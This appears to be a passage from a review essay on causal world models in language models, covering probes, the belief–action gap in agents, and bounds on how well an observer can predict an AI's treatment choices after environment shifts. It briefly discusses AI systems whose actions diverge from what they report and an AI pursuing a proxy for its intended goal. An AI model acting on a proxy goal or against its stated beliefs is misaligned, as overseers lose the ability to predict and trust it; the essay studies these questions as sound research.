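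The result is weaker than the paper claims. It applies to an idealized form of training in which the network's features hardly change, and real training may change them a lot. A small margin can still favour the right answer. The paper's main illustration is also mistaken. It compares a chain, A → B → C, with a fork, A ← B → C, but both imply the same pattern of independence, so no method could use that pattern to tell them apart.

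Roy and Parbhoo's remedy is to ask the LLM simpler questions, such as whether C would change if someone intervened on A, and have an outside program combine the answers by Bayes's rule. Without any training, this raised the F1 score of the model GLM-5.1 on Corr2Cause from 34.2 to 93.2. However, nobody carries out the interventions, so the LLM has to infer their results from the same correlations. The proof that the method finds the right structure assumes that the LLM's answers are usually correct, but the LLM could only guess between the chain and the fork. The higher score therefore suggests that LLMs reason better about causes in small steps, not that the method gives them the information real interventions would provide.

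Roy and Parbhoo also tested structures with up to 24 variables, but every claim in that test was false. A trained RoBERTa model got 52.2 per cent right, and GLM-5.1 with the outside program got 86.0 per cent. A program that rejected every claim would get 100 per cent, so these scores don't show whether either system can recognize a true claim.

Other recent results are mixed. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) reports that LLMs consistently claim too many causal links, and that their scores fall when the evaluation takes uncertainty into account. But *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (Prasad and Obeid Guzman, 2026) reports that an LLM-based method did better than standard algorithms on several time series, despite using shorter sequences. The method uses LLMs' ability to predict, which may be greater than their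 ability to judge causal claims in words.

### Different routes to the same situation

Another kind of test varies the history that leads to a situation. If two taxi routes end at the same corner, the same turns are possible next, so a driver with a coherent map should continue in the same way after either. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, based their measures on a theorem about this idea and applied them to games, logic puzzles and navigation. The models they tested did well on existing tests of world models, but their world models were much less coherent by the new measures. This incoherence can make a model fail on a slightly different task.

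*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) builds on this work and warns that probes can make a world model look sounder than it is. It cites evidence that the Othello network's representation of the board influences its output, and evidence that the network's world model is fragmented. These findings can both be true, because the network could use its representation of the board to choose every move even if that representation is wrong after some sequences of moves.

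### Why decodable information may not control an action

Suppose two units in a small network, A and B, each record whether there is smoke, but only A affects whether the network sounds an alarm. A probe can read the presence of smoke perfectly from either unit, but changing B does not affect the alarm. A successful probe therefore does not show that the network uses the information in that unit. Now suppose the alarm sounds if either unit indicates smoke. When there is smoke, switching off A alone still does nothing, because B keeps the alarm on. An edit can therefore have no effect even when the network uses the information in the edited unit.

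Probes can also rely on patterns that hold only under their training conditions. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) trained decoders to read an environment's mechanism from the internal activity of a frozen LLM. In the original setting, a simple decoder found substantial information about the mechanism. When the delay between actions and their effects changed, it scored only 0.583, and a more flexible decoder scored 0.250.

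*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that if a probe can predict a later event in a story, the LLM may be planning that event, or the information the probe uses may only help the LLM predict the current word. To show planning, a researcher would have to change that information and find an effect on both the later event and the text that prepares for it.

### The belief–action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the information in GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity with the moves it made. They used a grid world like that of Arghal and colleagues, in which the model had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. They used probes to estimate the probability of each state of the game, and used the model's moves to estimate how much it valued each state. The *belief–action gap* is the expected value that, according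 to these estimates, the model loses by not making the best move.

Suppose the probes give a 60 per cent chance that the model is in square A and a 40 per cent chance that it is in square B. Moving right leads to a state worth 3 from A and 0 from B, for an average of 1.8. Moving up leads to a state worth 1 from A and 2 from B, for an average of 1.4. If the model moves up, the gap between its move and the better one is 0.4. A player who knew the true square could get an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so not knowing the square lowers the average by another 0.8.

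Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it could reason first. The loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning therefore made the model's moves fit the decoded information better, even though that information was less precise. The probes identified the model's exact position in 34.8 per cent of new cases before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. The position may still have been available in parts of the network's activity that the probes did not read.

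The estimated values are rough, predicting 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four directions. Part of the gap may come from errors in the estimates rather than from moves that conflict with what the model "knows". More direct evidence of such conflict comes from three cases in which the model walked into a wall, although it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. These cases are illustrations and don't show how common the problem is.

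### Editing the reasoning and the activations

Okcu and colleagues also intervened on the model's written reasoning and on its internal activity, then made it choose a move at once:

| Intervention | Effect on the move |
|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with part of the reasoning from another decision | The other decision's move gets a probability of 60–67%, and the original move 13–17% |
| Add a sentence saying that the model's second choice is correct | The model switches to it in every case when its confidence is below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when its confidence is at least 95% |
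| Add a neutral sentence | The preferred move changes in 9.6% of cases |
| Push the internal activity in a direction associated with another move | The model makes that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random push |
| Replace all of the activity for the last 12 tokens of reasoning | The model makes the new move in up to 20.8% of cases |

The written reasoning therefore strongly influenced the move, while the tested edits to internal activity had little effect, even though a probe could read from that activity how settled the model's choice was. The researchers caution that the network may still use this information. The edits may have had little effect because the original reasoning stays in the context, so the model can recover its earlier choice from the text. The probe also measured how settled the choice was, whereas the edits were meant to change which move the model made. A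 place in the network that carries good information about confidence may be a poor place to change the choice.

### Decisive information in the prompt

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests whether an agent's action follows the information in its prompt that should determine it. The agent picks one of six actions, such as option A, option B or a veto. Changing that information, for example by adding a reason to veto, should change the action in a particular way, while changing an irrelevant detail should leave it unchanged. Jia fixes the correct action in advance and does not label it as the answer in the prompt. For each type of information, the agent's score is the share of relevant changes after which it acts correctly, minus the share of irrelevant changes after which it changes its action. An agent that acts at random or always does the same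 thing therefore scores badly.

With the full information, Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8 per cent of the time. When Jia removed only the decisive part, this fell to 3.7 per cent. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max chose correctly every time, whether they saw all of the information or only the decisive part. But the decisive part contained the code for the correct action, so the models could choose correctly by copying it. When the prompt contained the decisive part from a different case, GPT-5.4 mini still followed it 95.8 per cent of the time, so the text controlled its action whether or not the text applied to the case.

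In a more practical test, six models had to find the file that needed changing in 300 real software problems. Adding a measure of causal state binding to an existing set of predictors raised concordance from 0.873 to 0.935. This suggests that the measure adds useful information about reliability, at least for locating files, though the main analysis did not test whether the models could then fix the problems. Jia explicitly makes no claim about the models' internal mechanisms, since all the interventions were on text.

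### Passing one test and failing another

A thermostat can pass a test of its internal state without adapting to the world. If an engineer alters its temperature reading, the thermostat switches the heating on or off, so the reading controls its action. But as in Levine's example, connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner doesn't change its rule. Successful edits show that a piece of information affects an action, but they don't show that the system would change its policy if the action had other effects.

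A simple program that repeats whichever move has brought it the most cheese will adapt to reversed ice after enough trials, which is evidence that its choices depend on their results. But it stores only an average score for each move, so it has no representation of ice that an engineer could edit, and it can't answer questions about what would happen if the floor were dry.

An LLM could answer such questions correctly and still act badly. Its answers to the collider tasks can show that its judgements follow a consistent causal structure, but it may not use that structure when it acts, or it may copy a suggestion from its prompt. The walls in the grid world and the bids in the auctions are small examples of this gap between what an LLM says and does.

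An experiment could test whether an LLM's moves and its answers about them have a common cause, using the direction of the slip as the variable for both. With the LLM playing the mouse, researchers could reverse the direction in which the ice makes it slip and see whether it learns to turn left, then ask it where it would land if it turned right. They could then edit the internal activity that seems to represent the direction of the slip. If the edit changes both the move and the answer, the results fit a causal model with an arrow from that representation to each of them. If it changes only the answer, the model needs a separate path from the ice to the move.

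## What a causal model lets an observer predict in new environments

Suppose a hospital has watched an AI system choose treatments for a year. It now plans to give every patient a second drug that changes blood pressure, and wants to know which treatment the AI will then choose. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can infer about such a choice from past behaviour if the AI maximizes expected utility under a causal model that fits everything the hospital has observed. They find that the hospital can sometimes rule out a treatment but often can't, because causal models that fit the same observations may imply different effects of the new drug.

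### Grounding and the preference gap

The AI's world model is an SCM that includes its decision d, the inputs it sees (its context c), a utility Y between 0 and 1, and possibly other variables. The AI is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision:

P̂(v | do(d)) = P(v | do(d)), for every decision d and all values v of the variables.

The hat marks the AI's own model. A grounded AI's model correctly predicts how often each treatment works, but it may be wrong about why. Grounding is an assumption that Bellot and colleagues consider reasonable for a system trained by reinforcement learning in the environment in question.

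In that environment, an observer with the same statistics can predict the AI's choice by calculating which decision has the highest average utility. After a shift σ, the choice depends on the *preference gap*, which is the difference between the expected utilities of two decisions according to the AI's model:

Δ(d over d*) = Ê[Y | do(σ, d), c] − Ê[Y | do(σ, d*), c].

If the gap is positive, the AI prefers d to d*. The observer doesn't know the AI's model, so the theorems use the smallest gap among all the models that fit the observations. If even that gap is positive, the AI will not choose d*. An AI is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and *strongly predictable* if only one decision remains. With two treatments, these properties are equivalent. With many options, weak predictability can still be valuable if it rules out the dangerous decisions.

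### Two models of the same patients

In the paper's main example, an AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure (Z) is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, who differ in ways that nobody observes:

| Patient type | Blood pressure (Z) | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails | Works |
| 2 | 0 | Fails | Works |
| 3 | 0 | Works | Fails |
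| 4 | 1 | Works | Works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so a grounded AI that can't see blood pressure chooses treatment 1.

The second drug then fixes Z at 1 for everybody. Types 1 and 4 already had that blood pressure, so their results stay the same. Nobody has ever seen the other three types with Z = 1, and two causal models, which we can call A and B, make different assumptions about them:

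| Patient type, with Z fixed at 1 | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 3 | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| 5 | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| Success rate | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would choose treatment 1, and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0. Both models fit the hospital's records perfectly, and more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. Model A is the true one in this example, so an AI with model B would start choosing the worse treatment even though its predictions had been accurate until then.

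### How far apart the models can be

The records do limit the disagreement. Before the second drug, 40 per cent of patients had Z = 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half of them, or 20 per cent of all patients. For the remaining 60 per cent, either treatment might always work or never work once Z is 1. Treatment 1 must therefore work for between 40 and 100 per cent of patients after the change, and treatment 0 for between 20 and 80 per cent. The smallest possible gaps are

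Δ(1 over 0) = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4,

Δ(0 over 1) = 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8.

Model B reaches the limit of −0.4. In model A, treatment 0 is worse by only 0.6, so reaching −0.8 requires a different model, where treatment 1 works for everybody and treatment 0 works only for type 4. Since both limits are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Without any records, both limits would be −1.

### The condition for ruling out a decision

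The reasoning follows a method that James Robins, Charles Manski and Judea Pearl used between 1989 and 1999 to bound the effects of treatments. Bellot and colleagues apply it to an AI's beliefs. For an intervention do(z) in a context c, their condition uses three statistics about each decision d: the share p of patients who had both the context c and Z = z, the average utility m of these patients, and the share r of patients for whom Z had another value. With p*, m* and r* as the same statistics about d*, they prove that the observer can rule out d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

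m · p / (p + r) > (m* · p* + r*) / (p* + r*).

The left side is the lowest expected utility that d could have after the intervention, and the right side is the highest that d* could have. If there is no context and the decision doesn't influence Z, the condition becomes

P(z) · (E_d[Y | z] − E_d*[Y | z]) > 1 − P(z).

Here E_d[Y | z] is the average utility of decision d among patients who already had Z = z. The advantage of d among these patients must outweigh the worst case for everybody else. In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. If 80 per cent of patients already had Z = 1, with the same success rates among them, the left side would be 0.4 and the right side 0.2. The gap would then be at least 0.2, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Because no advantage can exceed 1, the observer can rule out a treatment only if more than half of the patients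 already had the blood pressure that the drug produces.

Predictions for a narrow context are harder. Suppose that a tenth of the patients in this second hospital are over 80, and that their blood pressures and success rates are like everybody else's. The smallest gap for them is (0.08 × 0.5 − 0.2)/0.28 = −0.57, compared with 0.2 for patients in general. It is lower because the formula covers the possibility that the drug changes the context, which would bring in patients who were outside it before. A drug can't change a patient's age, and if the observer adds this fact, the smallest gap is 0.2 again.

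### Observing several environments

Observations from a partly altered environment can also narrow the limits. Suppose the hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and cholesterol. In its current records, 40 per cent of patients have both at the planned values, so the other 60 per cent could respond in any way under the plan. A second hospital, where the AI is also grounded, already fixes blood pressure, and 80 per cent of its patients have the planned cholesterol. If treatment 1 has an advantage of 50 percentage points among each hospital's patients with the planned values, the smallest possible gap is −0.4 using the first hospital's records and 0.2 using the second's.

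The observer can also combine limits from different environments, using the highest lower limit for one treatment from one hospital and the lowest upper limit for the other treatment from another. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding an environment never widens the limits. They also state that the combined limits are exact, but their proof covers only the case of two environments that together alter every variable in the planned shift.

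### Shifts that nobody has specified

An AI will often know that something has changed but not how. Suppose it learns only that blood pressure has different causes in a new hospital. Bellot and colleagues prove that the preference gap can then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the records contain, so the observer cannot rule out any value. For example, the new hospital might reverse everybody's blood pressure, giving every type of patient a value they had never had before. No past result would then apply to them, and the AI could believe that treatment 0 now works for everybody and treatment 1 for nobody.

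A real AI would probably not expect a complete reversal. The theorem includes this possibility because it covers every model that fits the data, however plausible or implausible. The paper acknowledges that this may be a limitation. Assigning probabilities to the models would give narrower predictions, but the observer would need to know which models the AI is likely to have.

A little information about the new environment helps. Suppose the AI moves to an older population and learns that 90 per cent of patients there have Z = 1. If only the causes of blood pressure have changed, the five types are still equally common. With Z = 1, treatment 0 can work for at most 80 per cent of all patients, and treatment 1 can fail for at most 60 per cent. In the worst case, both groups fall entirely within the 90 per cent with Z = 1. Treatment 0 then works for 80 out of every 90 patients with Z = 1 and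 treatment 1 for only 30, a gap of about −0.56.

For the opposite comparison, the paper's formula gives a lower bound of −1, which is uninformative. This is too pessimistic, because treatment 0 must work at least 10 times out of 90 and treatment 1 can work at most 90 times out of 90, so the gap is at least −0.89. Bellot and colleagues say that the formula is not exact, and that an AI may be predictable even when the formula suggests otherwise.

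### Beliefs about fairness and harm

The same method can limit what an AI believes about the fairness of its decisions. The *counterfactual fairness gap* takes the members of one group and compares the utility that the AI expects a decision to give them with the utility it thinks they would have had as members of another group. If a treatment works for 70 per cent of women, a grounded AI could believe that it would have worked for all of these women, or none of them, had they been men. The gap can therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. In general,

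−E_d[Y | z₀, c] ≤ gap ≤ 1 − E_d[Y | z₀, c],

where z₀ is the group that the people actually belong to. This range always includes zero and always has a width of 1. Behaviour can therefore never prove that the AI considers a decision unfair, or that it considers the decision nearly fair. Records of men don't help, because the AI may believe that men and women also differ in ways nobody observes. But the observer can still see whether the AI gives men and women different treatments.

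The paper's appendix considers another measure, in which a person's group changes while all other variables stay fixed. Suppose half of the patients are women, and the treatment works for 70 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men. With no other context, the measure lies between −0.4 and 0.6. Bellot and colleagues present these limits as more informative, and the limits can show that the perceived discrimination is not extreme. But they can't prove that there is any, because the lower limit is never above P(c) − 1 and the upper limit is never below 1 − P(c), so zero always lies between them.

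Observers can learn more about perceived harm. A decision harms a patient, in the sense used here, if the patient would have done better under a default decision. Suppose treatment 1 is the default, with a success rate of 60 per cent, and the AI considers treatment 0, with 40 per cent. A grounded AI must believe that treatment 0 would harm at least 20 per cent of patients, since that is the difference between the success rates. It can't believe that more than 60 per cent would suffer harm, because treatment 0 fails for only 60 per cent. For a default d₀ and a decision d, the limits are

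max{0, E_d₀[Y | c] − E_d[Y | c]} ≤ harm ≤ min{E_d₀[Y | c], 1 − E_d[Y | c]}.

The theorem's printed limits on harm are actually limits on the probability that both decisions work. If two treatments each work for 90 per cent of patients, the printed formula implies that choosing one over the other harms 80 to 90 per cent of patients, although the chosen treatment fails for only 10 per cent. The corrected formula gives 0 to 10 per cent. The paper's conclusion that an observer can approximately infer an AI's beliefs about harm still holds.

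### Weaker assumptions

Bellot and colleagues also recalculate the limits under weaker assumptions, and under one stronger assumption about causal structure. For the original hospital, with Z fixed at 1, the smallest gaps are:

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's probabilities are off by up to 10 percentage points | −0.60 | −0.90 |
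| The AI has its own idea of success, which includes at least 90 per cent of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI is grounded, and fitness explains any hidden link between blood pressure and results | 0.32 | −0.68 |

In the second row, the error is the total probability that must be moved between outcomes to correct the AI's beliefs about a treatment. For example, the AI might believe that 30 per cent of patients have Z = 1 and succeed on treatment 1, when the true figure is 40 per cent. It might also put the equivalent figure for treatment 0 at 30 per cent instead of 20. After the change, treatment 1's success rate could then be as low as 30 per cent and treatment 0's as high as 90 per cent. The paper reports slightly narrower limits of −0.55 and −0.88 because its random samples of possible beliefs missed the most extreme ones.

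An AI may also fail to choose the best option according to its own model. If it reliably avoids a decision only when another is better by more than λ, the observer can rule out a decision only when the smallest gap exceeds λ, instead of zero. In the hospital where 80 per cent of patients already had Z = 1, the smallest gap was 0.2, so the observer could still rule out treatment 0 if λ were 0.1 but not if it were 0.3. A single threshold only crudely describes an LLM that samples its answers, because the LLM may occasionally choose a much worse option. A random utility model would predict how often this happens.

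The third row concerns an AI that pursues a proxy for the intended goal. It counts at least 90 per cent of real successes as successes, but might also count any number of failures as successes. By the AI's standard, treatment 1 has a success rate of at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent, while treatment 0 might reach 100 per cent, so the first limit is 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. If the AI also counted at least 90 per cent of real failures as failures, this limit would improve to −0.46. Without any assumption about how the proxy relates to the real goal, both limits would be −1.

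Knowledge of causal structure can help much more. The paper gives a formula for this case but no numbers, so the last row uses invented success rates for fit and unfit patients. Half of the patients with Z = 1 are fit. Treatment 1 works for everyone in both groups, whereas treatment 0 works for 80 per cent of the fit and 20 per cent of the unfit. Suppose the observer knows that, apart from fitness, nothing unobserved influences both blood pressure and the result. These success rates will then still hold when the drug fixes Z at 1. Only the share of fit patients is uncertain, and it must be between 20 and 80 per cent. Treatment 0 will therefore work for at most 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 per cent of patients, so the AI will choose treatment 1. This prediction depends on the AI making the same assumption about fitness, so the observer would have to tell the AI to assume this or find out whether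 it already does.

### Applying the bounds to a language model

Bellot and colleagues did not test their bounds on a language model, and describe the work as "mostly theoretical in nature". To run such a test, an experimenter would need to know how often each decision leads to each outcome. An LLM that always chooses treatment 1 provides no records of treatment 0, and the theorems assume that every decision has some chance of occurring in every situation. The experimenter could collect the missing records by assigning treatments at random, without involving the LLM.

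The formulas for the bounds contain only statistics about outcomes, so any two grounded AIs with the same goal have the same bounds, even if their choices differ. Observing an AI's choices is mainly useful for checking that it is grounded and has the goal the observer attributes to it.

To check grounding, the experimenter could ask the LLM how often each combination of blood pressure and result occurs with each treatment, and compare its answers with the records. The paper doesn't use such answers, because an AI may not act on what it says. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that strong models often do act on the probabilities they state, and the experimenter could check this by offering the LLM bets on the same combinations. The experimenter could estimate λ by having the LLM choose between treatments with known success rates, which would show how large a difference it reliably acts on.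 Having the LLM sort past results into successes and failures would show how closely its idea of success matches the intended one.

The LLM must know about the second drug and understand that it fixes everybody's blood pressure. If it doesn't know, it will choose as before, and the observer can predict this from the old records. If it treats Z = 1 as an ordinary observation about a patient, it will compare the old success rates of 100 and 50 per cent and choose treatment 1, regardless of its causal model.

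This also makes a correct prediction hard to interpret. In the hospital where 80 per cent of patients already had Z = 1, the theorem predicts that a grounded LLM will not choose treatment 0. If the LLM chooses it, at least one of the assumptions is false. But if the LLM chooses treatment 1, it may only be following the better record among patients with Z = 1. An LLM that did this would pass every test based on the simplified formula, because there the theorem can only rule out decisions with a worse record among those patients. A more informative experiment would give the LLM the original hospital's records, with an explanation that fits model A in one prompt and model B in another. An LLM that reasons from a causal model should choose treatment 1 after the first explanation and treatment 0 after the second.

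Other assumptions would limit which tasks are suitable. The bounds assume unlimited data, so the experimenter would have to allow for sampling error if there were few patients. The bounds may also be unreliable when effects influence their own causes, as when an agent's earlier actions change what it sees later. Developers may also have trained an LLM never to take certain actions, however useful they seem, and maximizing expected utility doesn't describe such a rule.

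### If the system has no stable causal model

Bounds that assume a causal model may be worthless for an LLM that doesn't have one. If an LLM picks whichever treatment the prompt lists first, it may well choose one that the observer has ruled out. This is a realistic worry, because some of the portfolio choices described earlier depended on the order of the options. Bellot and colleagues accept that their approach assumes a degree of rationality and consistency that some systems may lack.

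Adding the order or wording of the prompt to the causal model doesn't solve the problem by itself. A wording that has never occurred before has a past probability of zero, and the theorem then gives a limit of −1. The observer would have to assume that wording has no effect on patients and that the LLM knows this. An LLM whose behaviour still depended on the wording would violate these assumptions.

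Instability alone is less of a problem, because the bounds cover every grounded model. An LLM could switch from one grounded model to another between conversations without violating them, as long as each choice maximizes expected utility under some grounded model. If its probabilities also vary between conversations, the observer must allow for the largest error rather than the average. For example, an LLM whose estimates are right on average but sometimes off by 10 percentage points belongs in the second row of the table of assumptions.

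Halpern and Piermont's axioms would justify assuming a causal model, but they would not justify assuming grounding, since the model may be false. The bounds are less necessary for an agent that meets Richens and Everitt's condition of low regret after many shifts. An observer who knew the true causal model could predict that agent's choices after those shifts directly, by working out which decisions are nearly optimal. The bounds are most useful when the AI is accurate in its usual environment but nobody knows how well it will do in the new one.
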